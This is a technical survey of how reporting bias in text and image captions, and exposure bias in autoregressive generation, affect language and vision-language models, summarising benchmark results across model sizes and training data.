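For black sheep this is 200/295, or 68 percent. A model minimizes its loss by giving "black" a probability of 68 percent whenever a writer is about to name a sheep's color, even though only 5 percent of the sheep are black. Ten times as much text would contain 950 mentions of white sheep and 2,000 of black sheep, which gives the same 68 percent. Dividing each count by its mention rate would recover the true numbers, but those rates can't be calculated from the counts.

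However, this error occurs only in certain contexts. People nearly always write "white" after the words "most sheep are", so a model that matches the text exactly will do the same. A model can therefore learn the right answer from text in one context and the wrong frequency in another.

### Tests on early models

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in blanks, and GPT-2, which continues text. They gave the models openings such as "The person is" and compared the probabilities of verbs with how often people do these things in a lifetime, based on American statistics. All three models did worse than simple phrase counts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real frequencies was 2.94 for the counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models were closer to reality than the counts for blinking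 and eating, but they exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the text did. Part of BERT's error on dying may come from biased sampling, because it was trained on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people.

The test is harsh. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that a model's scores aren't frequencies, and there is little reason to expect a model to continue "The person is" with "breathing", even if it has learned that people breathe constantly.

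They also asked models to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The models scored between 43 and 61 percent, while always picking the same option would have scored 55 percent. When GPT-2 XL continued a sentence about a man turning on a faucet, one continuation had the water flowing and another had the man's blood spraying everywhere.

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, studied color because people can easily provide the right answers. "Green banana" is 332 percent more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitized books. Paik and colleagues had crowd workers rate how often each of 521 objects appears in each of 11 colors, and had models complete sentences such as "Most bananas are". On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the models' color rankings had an average correlation of about 63 with phrase counts from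 the books and only 40 to 43 with people's ratings.

Reporting bias should be strongest for objects with one typical color, such as carrots. In the books, 5.6 percent of references to these objects included a color, compared with 20.3 percent for objects that come in any color, such as shirts. The best model named the typical color of single-color objects 42.9 percent of the time, about as often as a program that picked the most frequent phrase (43.9 percent). Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits training on text alone.

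### Larger and newer models

This conclusion didn't hold for typical colors. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave the same objects to much larger models, using the prompt "It is known that most bananas have the color". These are the results for single-color objects, with estimated sizes for GPT-3:

| Model | Parameters | Right color, no examples in the prompt | Right color, five examples |
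|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 350 million | 20.2% | 19.7% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 30.8% | 32.3% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 39.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 71.2% | 82.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 44.4% | 73.2% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 53.0% | 80.8% |

As PaLM grew from 8 to 540 billion parameters, its correlation with people's ratings of all 521 objects rose from 52.6 to 66.2, while its correlation with phrase counts fell slightly, from 62.0 to 60.1. Liu and colleagues examined ten remaining errors and considered only one a clear mistake (red picnic baskets).

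Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may pick up colors described in longer passages, or may learn that "most" calls for the typical color. The second explanation fits the sheep example and would also explain why five examples raised PaLM's accuracy by 28 points. Those five examples contained no information about the object in question, but they made it clear that the answer should be a typical color.

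PaLM is from 2022, and current models very probably name typical colors at least as well. But knowing the typical color is easier than knowing how often each color occurs, and newer models can err in the opposite direction. *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* (2024) found that GPT-4's associations between colors and words were concentrated on fewer options than people's or GPT-3's. Such a model might say that sheep are white every time, even when asked to describe a realistic flock.

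Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, compared what 21 recent models generate freely with what they can report when asked. They gave each model 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and had it list four properties or situations it associated with each. Another model sorted the answers into four kinds: the senses and movement, emotions and internal states, social life, and verbal associations. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did. Across words, the correlation between a model's answers and people's never exceeded 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models were not reliably better.

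When the models instead rated 751 nouns directly on qualities such as color, emotion and touch, the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, not far from the human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did better. Reporting bias could explain part of this difference, since writers who mention justice seldom describe how it feels, but Chlapanis and colleagues didn't test the cause. Their results show that a model may leave out something it can report when asked.

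### Familiar statements in inference tasks

How often a statement appears in text can also affect how a model reasons about it. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked models whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. The researchers replaced the original premises with random ones like the second, so "yes" was nearly always wrong.

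They separately asked each model whether the conclusion was true, as a sign that its training text had contained the claim. Models wrongly answered "yes" to the inference question about twice as often when they considered the conclusion true. McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias. A related bias concerns how common the wording is. Models were more likely to accept an invalid inference from a rarer phrase to a more common one:

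| Model | Increase in wrong "yes" answers when the model considered the conclusion true | Increase when the premise had the rarer wording |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.2 times | 1.8 times |
| PaLM 540B | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |

The second habit often gives the right answer, because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones. For example, "sprint" is rarer than "run", and sprinting implies running. But word frequency has no direct connection to logic. LLaMA and PaLM were base models, which suggests that both biases come from pretraining.

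McKenna and colleagues couldn't search the training text, so they measured attestation indirectly, and a model may consider a claim true without having read it. About 10 percent of the random premises happened to imply the conclusion. The models they tested are now several generations old. Newer reasoning models did very well on Gu and Chen's simple inferences, but that test didn't pair familiar conclusions with irrelevant premises.

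### Rare facts and unstated facts

How well a model knows a fact depends strongly on how many training documents mention it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched publicly available training data for documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55 percent when there were about 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 points for every tenfold increase. These counts overstate how many documents are useful, since only a third of those in a checked sample contained enough information to answer the question.

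People given the relevant text did best on the questions about obscure facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on the full data and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on the sampled questions that had many relevant documents in the full data, which is good evidence that training on such documents causes the model to know the answers.

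Recent models still show the same pattern. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. For 16 of the models, they fitted the formula

$$\text{quality}=\sigma(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of publications on the topic, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. By this formula, a model with ten times as many parameters gains as much as it would from a topic with about 1,600 times as many publications.

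DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rural topic. The estimate is very rough, because the formula explains only 60 percent of the variation and the largest model used to fit it had 405 billion parameters.

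Better training methods don't seem to replace size for factual recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 facts that can't be worked out from other facts. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of parameters, but newer models were not significantly more accurate than older ones of the same size. On reasoning tests, by contrast, small models have caught up with much larger older ones.

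More text of the same kind can help with rare facts because it adds mentions of them. The gain is slow, and Kandpal and colleagues found that different web collections cover much the same facts, so a new collection may add little about facts that are rare in the old one. More text of the same kind doesn't help with facts that nobody states, and where people mention the exception more than the rule, ten times as much text will have the same imbalance.

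Text implies many facts that nobody states directly. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. More text contains more such clues, and a larger model may be better at combining them, so it is hard to predict which unstated facts a model cannot learn. Gordon and Van Durme worried that reporting bias might set an upper bound on what programs can learn from text. If such a bound exists, it is higher than the early color experiments suggested.

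### Supplying what people leave out

In early work, Gordon and Schubert searched for these clues with simple sentence patterns, to learn how often people do everyday things. For example, "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least daily. The method works only where such sentences exist. Shwartz and Choi tried a similar pattern with language models, but it usually lowered the models' scores because they handled negation badly. One model treated it as plausible that a cook ran out of onions, "yet, for some reason", the cook's eyes did not water.

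Developers can also collect the missing knowledge by asking people for it. Grice's maxims explain why this works. "Bananas are yellow" is a strange thing to tell a friend but an informative answer to a child who asks what color bananas are. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) says that large collections of commonsense statements overcame reporting bias in text. The paper doesn't test this claim, and the color results suggest that much of the improvement came from training larger models on ordinary text.

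Extra training text won't correct reporting bias if it has the same bias as the original text. When Shwartz and Choi trained BERT and RoBERTa on 1.2 million more Wikipedia sentences that mention colors, the models' accuracy at restoring a hidden color word rose from 49–56 percent to 68–70 percent. But the correct answers also came from Wikipedia, where the most common color for a banana is green. The models became better at predicting what people write, which may have made them worse at predicting the color of real bananas.

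Synthetic text, which a model writes for training, has the same weakness if the model writes the way people do. Kamath and colleagues found that model-written image captions still leave out much of what people omit, though specific instructions get more of it included. For text, a developer could ask a model thousands of direct questions about ordinary objects and events and train on the answers. The results of Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that this would recover information that models have learned but leave out unless asked. It can't supply information the model hasn't learned, and someone still has to think of the questions.

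Changing the frequencies throughout the training text would be a mistake, because a model also has to learn what people normally mention. Someone who asks for a short story doesn't want to read about every breath the characters take. Adding direct answers about the world avoids this problem, since the model can learn these facts and still leave them out where people wouldn't mention them.

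## Reporting bias in image captions: a test of whether scale helps

Researchers need outside information, such as crash statistics or people's ratings of banana colors, to learn what people omit from ordinary text. Captions make this easier because the picture shows what the writer could have mentioned. If a photo shows six cats to the left of a sofa and the caption reads "a group of cats", the writer left out their number and position.

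A vision-language model processes images as well as text. Most such models learn partly from captions on the web, usually the alt-text that websites provide for people who can't see an image. A generative model, such as GPT-4o, feeds the image into a language model as part of the context and then writes text. A contrastive model, such as OpenAI's CLIP, writes nothing. It turns each image into one vector (a list of numbers) and each caption into another, and scores how well they match. For a batch of $N$ images and their captions, the training loss is

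$$\mathcal L=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

where $u_i$ is the vector of image $i$, $v_j$ is the vector of caption $j$ and $\tau$ is a temperature. The loss falls when an image matches its own caption better than it matches the other captions in the batch. A second term does the same for each caption.

### What captions leave out

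Kamath and colleagues studied four kinds of information that captions tend to omit: position, number, negation and time. They explain the omissions with Grice's maxims of conversation. "A cat left of a dog" singles out the cat without explaining why and doesn't specify whose left is meant, so people write "a cat and a dog". Few readers care whether there are exactly six cats. People don't usually mention that a photo of a cat contains no parrots, or that a ball in the air will fall.

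To measure the omissions, the researchers searched for keywords in LAION-2B, a collection of about 2 billion English captions from the web. Many matches were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25", so they read 100 matches of each kind to estimate how many captions described something visible in the picture.

| Information | Keywords | Captions with a keyword | Estimated share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
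| Position | on top of, under, left of, right of | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Number | two to ten, 2 to 10 | 8.8% | 1.7% |
| Negation | not, n't | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Time | before, after | 0.9% | 0.2% |

By comparison, "black" alone appears in 3.2 percent of the captions. The corrected shares are rough and probably too low, since the searches didn't cover words such as "behind", "no" and "without". Even 0.1 percent of 2 billion captions is 2 million, so a model still trains on many descriptions of position.

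But the contrastive loss does little to train a model to use them. A model can match "a cat left of a dog" to its photo from the animals alone if no other photo in the batch shows a cat and a dog. The word "left" matters only if the batch also contains a picture with the dog on the left. At a rate of 0.1 percent, a batch of 32,000 captions has about 32 that describe position, so two that differ only in the position they describe will rarely appear in the same batch.

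### Larger models trained on ordinary captions

Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing benchmarks in which a model picks the right caption for an image. The position test has 412 photos of two household objects, one on, under, left of or right of the other. The number test has 507 images of 2 to 10 objects. The negation test has 800 images, each with four captions such as "a photo of a shirt that is not red". The right caption names a property the object lacks, and the other three name properties it has. The time test has 200 questions about whether a picture shows the moments before or after an event.

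They ran these tests on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION. In the table, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are the smallest models, and ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 are the largest:

| Model | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 30.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 58.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 27.7% | 48.1% | 12.7% | 55.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 28.4% | 64.1% | 12.3% | 52.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | 26.0% | 60.0% | 13.2% | 59.0% |
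| ViT-g/14 | 28.4% | 59.0% | 12.7% | 52.0% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

Counting is the only skill that clearly improved with size, and it is also the one that appears in the most captions. The counting scores may be somewhat inflated because the test images originally came from LAION.

The models score below chance on negation because they ignore "not". They treat "a shirt that is not red" as a good match for a red shirt, so they pick a property the shirt has and are right only when they misjudge the picture. Kamath and colleagues found that the negation score was about 100 minus the score for recognizing the property. A larger model with better vision would therefore score lower on negation, unless it also began to take "not" into account.

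Kamath and colleagues then tested 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million to 2 billion captions, and fitted curves of error against the amount of computation. Error on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, is known to fall steeply as computation increases. Error on position and time didn't fall at all, and error on negation fell only very slightly, remaining at about 87 percent. Error on counting did fall, but they estimate that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computation.

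That last estimate is less informative than the slopes. People scored 100 percent, so matching them requires zero error. Such curves are usually power laws, which never reach zero error on any test. Kamath and colleagues also acknowledge that the trends might not hold at much larger scales.

Captions translated from other languages didn't help either, which the researchers take as evidence that speakers of all languages omit the same things. But the model trained with translations scored 23.3 percent on counting, compared with 43.4 percent for the ordinary one, and that gap is hard to explain by what speakers mention. Other differences in the training data probably contributed.

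### Asking people for what they omit

To find out whether asking people for the missing information also works for captions, Kamath and colleagues had crowd workers caption the same 100 photos under four sets of instructions. One came from COCO, an older collection of captioned photos, and asked for nothing specific. Those from LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, two newer data sets, asked for counts and positions. The new instructions asked for all four kinds of information. These are the numbers of captions out of 100 that contained each kind:

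| Information | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

People can evidently supply this information, but mostly when asked for that particular kind. COCO's instructions told people not to describe what might have happened earlier or later, which could explain why so few of its captions mention time, but the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions didn't produce more. When the COCO instructions were combined with a 50-word minimum, the shares of captions that gave positions and numbers roughly doubled, but none of the 50 captions used negation or mentioned time.

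Researchers can also instruct a model to write the captions, but the captions may be wrong. In the LLaVA-1.5 data, partly written by GPT-4, 12.4 percent of texts contained counting words, but only about 6 percent contained usable counts. Many of the other texts with counting words gave the wrong number.

The team lacked the resources to build a full training set with the new instructions, so they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 13B on about 26,000 examples instead. Of these, 39 percent involved counting, the same share that their instructions had produced. The model's counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent. The same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7 percent, so the extra counting examples added 3.7 points, or about 19 of the 507 images. The counting examples came from an existing set of questions, not from captions written under the new instructions. The experiment is therefore better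 evidence about what people will write than about how much a model gains from training on it.

### Models trained on other data

Kamath and colleagues also tested generative models, and some of them did far better than OpenCLIP:

| Model | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 37.6% | 47.3% | 33.4% | 72.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.7% | 48.9% | 28.4% | 74.5% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
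| Qwen-VL 7B | 47.1% | 84.6% | 24.2% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3% | 85.8% | 56.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 90.9% | 22.2% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

Qwen2-VL has about as many parameters as its predecessor but scored more than twice as high on position, so size doesn't explain the gain. The cause is uncertain because its developers haven't fully disclosed its training data. For LLaVA-1.5, in contrast, the larger model scored 24 points higher than the smaller one on position, but little or no higher on the other tests.

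The share of captions that mention position doesn't explain these scores well. Molmo's training text had less usable spatial language than LLaVA-1.5's (2.2 against 4.7 percent), yet Molmo did much better. Its developers had given it the coordinates of objects in images, which convey position without a word like "left". The finding that scale doesn't help is therefore well supported for contrastive models trained on ordinary captions, but it doesn't hold for all larger models.

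No model in the study is newer than 2024, and the position test is now close to solved. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026), a model correctly answered 95.6 percent of yes-or-no questions about the same photos before any further training. On other spatial questions, size has mixed effects. When Qwen3-VL models answered directly in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026), accuracy rose from 81.1 percent at 8 billion parameters to 96.4 percent at 32 billion. But on questions that combine several viewpoints, *SATURN* (2026) found scores of 24, 29 and 26 percent for Qwen3-VL models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. The newer Qwen3.5, with only 9 billion parameters, scored 58 percent, level with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

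Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowBench*, compared size with purpose-built data more directly. Their questions describe how an object in a picture moves and ask about the scene afterwards, for example whether the object is now left or right of another. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on 420,000 questions about simulated rooms, whose answers a program can calculate, so nobody has to write a caption. These are results on real photos of tabletops:

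| Model | Left or right | Counting | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 52.2% | 38.2% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 58.9% | 43.5% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, fine-tuned | 70.3% | 29.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.1% | 82.1% | 88.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| People | 86.7% | 63.5% | 77.2% |
| Chance | 50.0% | 25.1% | 37.6% |

Quadrupling the number of parameters raised the overall score by 1.7 points, while adding the simulated data raised it by 16.9, although counting got worse. The test also requires a model to imagine a movement, so a low score can't be attributed to captions alone. The best proprietary models score higher than people on this test, but as with Qwen2-VL, outsiders can't tell how much of this comes from size and how much from data.

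Left and right can still be hard for models. In *SpatialChain* (2026), Claude 4.6 correctly answered 76 percent of "left of" questions and 83 percent of "right of" questions, compared with 93 percent for "in front of". Kamath and colleagues had also found left and right the hardest, which fits their explanation that writers avoid these words because the viewpoint is ambiguous.

Counting is another remaining weakness. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 gave the exact number for 74.4 percent of photos with 2 to 10 objects but only 24 percent of photos with 8 to 80, where it was off by 7 on average. As the number of objects rises, caption writers switch to phrases like "a group of". But Kamath and colleagues also noticed that few photos in their sample showed more than two of anything. A shortage of such photos would be a sampling problem, which asking for better captions wouldn't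 fix.

### Other explanations for the trouble with negation

Captions with negation are rare, but that may not be the main reason CLIP ignores "not". Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) give two other reasons in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*. The contrastive loss seldom requires a model to distinguish "a dog on the grass" from "a dog not on the grass", and a single vector per caption may not be able to represent objects, properties, positions and negation together. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) also attributes the problem to both scarce data and the way models compare images with text.

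Sammani and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell captions from their negated versions by CLIP's internal activity. It was right at least 99 percent of the time, but it may only have detected words like "not". In a more informative experiment, they shifted the activity toward the "negated" side during searches for images such as a supermarket with a shopping cart but no cashier. The share of searches whose top result was right rose from 44.9 to 54.3 percent, about the same as the 53.1 percent achieved by fine-tuning CLIP on 12 million image–text pairs with synthetic negated captions. CLIP therefore already held some usable information about negation, and the classifier needed only 4,000 captions and no images to find it.

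The content of the extra data also matters. On a different set of searches, fine-tuning on 120,000 examples that contrasted positions and properties as well as negation raised the score from 40.3 to 53.1 percent. The larger set of 12 million raised it only to 43.8 percent, though it did better on the simpler supermarket-style searches.

Generative models also handle negation poorly, even though they don't have to compress a caption into one vector. GPT-4o scored below chance on Kamath and colleagues' negation test, and current models often give the same answer to a text question and its negation.

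### More data and other kinds of bias

Two larger studies of contrastive models tested social biases and misleading associations, which are different from omission. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained models at Google DeepMind on 1, 10 and 100 billion image–text pairs. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so the computation was the same and the smaller data sets were repeated. For the largest model, the results included:

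| Measure (lower is better, except that 50% is neutral for "Male") | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Error on ImageNet | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| Error in matching photos to captions (COCO) | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Error in locating photos of household items | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Random images labeled "Male" rather than "Female" | 85.0% | 86.6% |
| Disparity between income groups | 33.0 | 32.1 |
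| Disparity between world regions | 3.0 | 2.7 |

More data helped most with images from varied cultures and with languages that are rare on the web. It didn't reduce the preference for "Male" or the association of women with jobs such as nurse and secretary. Wang and colleagues report that more data reduced disparities in accuracy between groups. This held for world regions at all three model sizes, but the disparity between income groups changed by less than one point and grew for one model.

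More data adds examples of uncommon household items, just as it adds examples of rare facts in text. But it leaves the skewed ratio of men to women about the same, as it does with sheep colors. Changing the mix of data can help further. When Wang and colleagues raised seven rare languages from 0.8 percent of the data combined to 1 percent each, results in those languages improved, while results elsewhere got slightly worse.

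*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compares 194 public models with up to 3.6 billion parameters. In one test, CelebA, models judge whether a person is blond, a trait they tend to associate with women. In another, UrbanCars, they identify the type of car when both the background and a nearby object can mislead them, as when a pickup truck is on a city street beside a traffic light. Both tests score a model by its accuracy on the group of images where it does worst.

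| | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with a larger network, same data | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

Larger networks recognized objects better but were no better at resisting misleading backgrounds. The amount of data was still a useful predictor, although these are correlations among models that also differ in other ways.

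Sarridis and colleagues also found that models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated data set, averaged 78.7 percent on UrbanCars, 25 points more than models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. They credit curation alone, but this is doubtful because models trained on DFN-2B averaged only 62.8 percent, about the same as those trained on the loosely filtered LAION-2B (62.2 percent). DFN-2B comes from the same filtering approach as DFNDR-2B, but without the extra step of "dataset reinforcement".

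## Exposure bias: trained on correct text, run on its own

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training a model on correct text and having it continue text it wrote itself. It would exist even if the training text were complete and accurate.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, define it with two distributions of preceding text. Let $c$ be the text before position $t$. In the training data it has the distribution $d^{\,t}_{\text{data}}$, and when the model writes with a given decoding method it has the distribution $d^{\,t}_{\text{model}}$. If $\ell(c)$ is the model's expected error on the next token after $c$, the total errors over $T$ tokens are

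$$L_{\text{train}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{c\sim d^{\,t}_{\text{data}}}\,\ell(c),\qquad L_{\text{use}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{c\sim d^{\,t}_{\text{model}}}\,\ell(c)$$

Training lowers the first total, but the second determines how well the model writes.

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) described the problem in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, for networks that captioned images, parsed sentences and recognized speech. An early mistake can put the network in a state that never occurred in training, where it makes more mistakes. Researchers in control and reinforcement learning already knew of such effects. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named the problem exposure bias later that year, in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They distinguished it from two other weaknesses: the loss scores single words although people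 judge whole sentences, and greedy decoding can miss the most probable sentence.

A model can make many errors without having any exposure bias. He, Zhang and colleagues' *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019) gives the example of a model that picks every word by its overall frequency and ignores the preceding text. It writes gibberish, but it does equally badly whether a person or the model wrote the preceding text. Unfamiliar subject matter is also a separate problem. A model trained on medical leaflets may do badly on film subtitles even when a person wrote every preceding word.

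Greedy decoding can also cause repetition, because the most probable text isn't typical text. A model that exactly matched the source of its training text would have no error after any text, and so no exposure bias, but greedy decoding could still make it repeat itself. To isolate exposure bias, an experimenter has to change who wrote the preceding text and keep everything else the same.

### The worst case

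The standard bound on total error comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert, such as a human driver. If the program drifts toward the edge of the road, it encounters views that are missing from the driver's recordings and may steer even worse. Arora and colleagues show that teacher forcing is equivalent to the simplest kind of imitation learning, with tokens as the actions. If the average error per step on correct text is $\varepsilon$, the total error over $T$ steps lies between $T\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$.

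Suppose a model has a 0.0001 chance of error at each step and writes 1,000 tokens. If the preceding text were always correct, it would make 0.1 errors on average. Now suppose that the first mistake makes every later token wrong as well. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs $T-t+1$ errors, and its probability is at most $\varepsilon$, so the expected number of errors is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\approx 50$$

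The general bound $T^2\varepsilon$ gives 100, which is looser. The exact figure is about 48, because a first mistake can occur at step $t$ only if all earlier steps were correct. About 90 percent of the texts contain no mistake, and in the others about half of the tokens are wrong on average.

The expected number of errors rises from 0.1 to about 50 only if the model never recovers from a mistake. If each mistake spoils ten tokens on average, the expected number is about 1, and it grows in proportion to length. Without recovery, it grows with the square of the length, so a model that writes texts twice as long needs a quarter of the error rate to make the same number of errors. In either case, a larger model with half the error rate makes roughly half as many errors. Only experiments can show how many further errors each mistake causes.

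### Excess accumulated error

Arora and colleagues measure how much error the model's own text adds. They need a reference distribution $o$, called the oracle, that gives the right probabilities for the next token after any text. The error after a text $c$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the oracle and the model:

$$\ell(c)=\sum_w o(w\mid c)\,\log\frac{o(w\mid c)}{p_\theta(w\mid c)}$$

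If $R(l)$ is the total of these errors over $l$ tokens when the model continues its own text, and $\varepsilon(l)$ is the average error per token on correct text, the excess accumulated error is

$$\%\text{ExAccErr}(l)=\frac{R(l)-l\,\varepsilon(l)}{l\,\varepsilon(l)}\times 100$$

For example, if the average error on correct text is 0.5 per token, the total over 100 tokens is 50. If the total on the model's own text is 70, the excess is 40 percent.

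The experiment used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. The model received the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and continued them to a maximum length of 512 tokens. The oracle was a GPT-2 model further trained on Wikipedia.

| Decoding method | Excess accumulated error | Repetition of four-token sequences (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search, 5 beams | 70% | 0.81 |
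| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.94 | 49% | 0.22 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Top-k sampling, *k* = 100 | 35% | 0.17 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |

The excess grew almost in proportion to length, so the total error grew almost with the square of the length, as in the worst case. But the excess was far smaller than the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ allows, which is almost 50,000 percent over 500 tokens.

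Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, can't detect this effect. It is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss on text that people wrote, so the model always predicts from correct preceding text. Arora and colleagues found that the logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on correct text, but only 0.40 with the average error on the model's own text. Changing the decoding method also leaves perplexity the same, while the excess error ranges from 25 to 70 percent.

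Arora and colleagues take the table as evidence that exposure bias contributes to repetitive text. But repetition could also raise the measured exposure bias, since greedy decoding can start a loop for other reasons, and the two models may disagree about what follows such unusual text. The oracle's probabilities after a strange passage may themselves be wrong, because it too learned from human text by teacher forcing. It also had extra training on Wikipedia that the tested model lacked, so some of the excess may arise because GPT-2 drifted away from Wikipedia's style.

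### Whether models recover

Tianxing He and colleagues had already questioned in 2019 whether errors build up at all. They reasoned that if exposure bias is serious, a model should write much better after a passage by a person than after a passage of its own. They trained an LSTM (an older recurrent design) and a 16-layer Transformer-XL on Wikipedia. They gave each model a 20-token opening, followed by 20 to 60 more tokens from either the real article or the model itself, and had it write another 20.

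Automatic scores for quality and diversity were at most about 1 percent better after real text, and the gap did not widen as the preceding text got longer. Passages of 80 or 100 tokens gave similar results. Human raters scored 250 continuations in each condition from 0 to 5 and also saw little difference. They rated quality 0.02 to 0.04 points higher after real text. They rated consistency with the preceding text 0.11 to 0.13 points higher, partly because a worse passage is harder to continue consistently.

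The models did write worse when the preceding text was badly damaged. Replacing 30 percent of its tokens with random ones cut the quality score by about 10 percent. Shuffling all its words cut the score by 6 to 10 percent, but the drop shrank as the model kept writing. He et al. call this self-recovery, and suggest that a model's own text is close enough to human text for the model to handle it well.

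To compare whole probability distributions, they also treated a large model as the true source of text and trained a smaller model on its output. The smaller model's predictions differed from the large model's by about 1 to 3 percent more after text the smaller model had written than after text the large model had written. After shuffled text, the predictions differed by almost 90 percent more.

The two studies are compatible if errors build up slowly, although these figures look hard to reconcile with the 39 percent that Arora and colleagues found for plain sampling. Length explains part of the difference. An excess of 39 percent at 500 tokens would have been about 5 percent at 60 tokens if it had built up evenly. The divergences that He and colleagues used also have an upper limit, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence can become very large when a model gives almost no probability to a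 token that is likely under the oracle. Neither study tested the large models that developers use today.

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argued that teacher forcing is not at fault. Training on correct preceding text follows from the chain rule and the aim of making the training text probable. A model that learned the distribution of that text perfectly would generate text with the same distribution, so there would be no mismatch. Schmidt sees exposure bias as a failure to generalize from the training examples, with generalization judged by some standard other than the probability of human text.

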